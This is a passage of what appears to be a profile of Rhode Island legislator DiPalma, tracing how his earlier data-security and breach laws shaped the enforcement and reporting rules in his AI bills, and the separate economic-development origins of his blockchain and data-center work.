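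The order of events suggests that breaches led him to the subject. He was working on data security ten years before the AI Committee existed, and he cited the transit authority's breach when he reopened the 2015 act. His AI bills also reuse parts of his data laws, notably enforcement by the attorney general alone and a minimum number of victims before a company must report. But much of that design may have come from elsewhere, since the ACLU of Rhode Island thought the 2025 bill was partly modeled on a Connecticut bill.

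DiPalma's work on blockchain and data centers seems to have a different origin from his work on stolen data. One began with tax breaks and the other with a search for pro-business laws, which is closer to the economic development he had promised in 2008.
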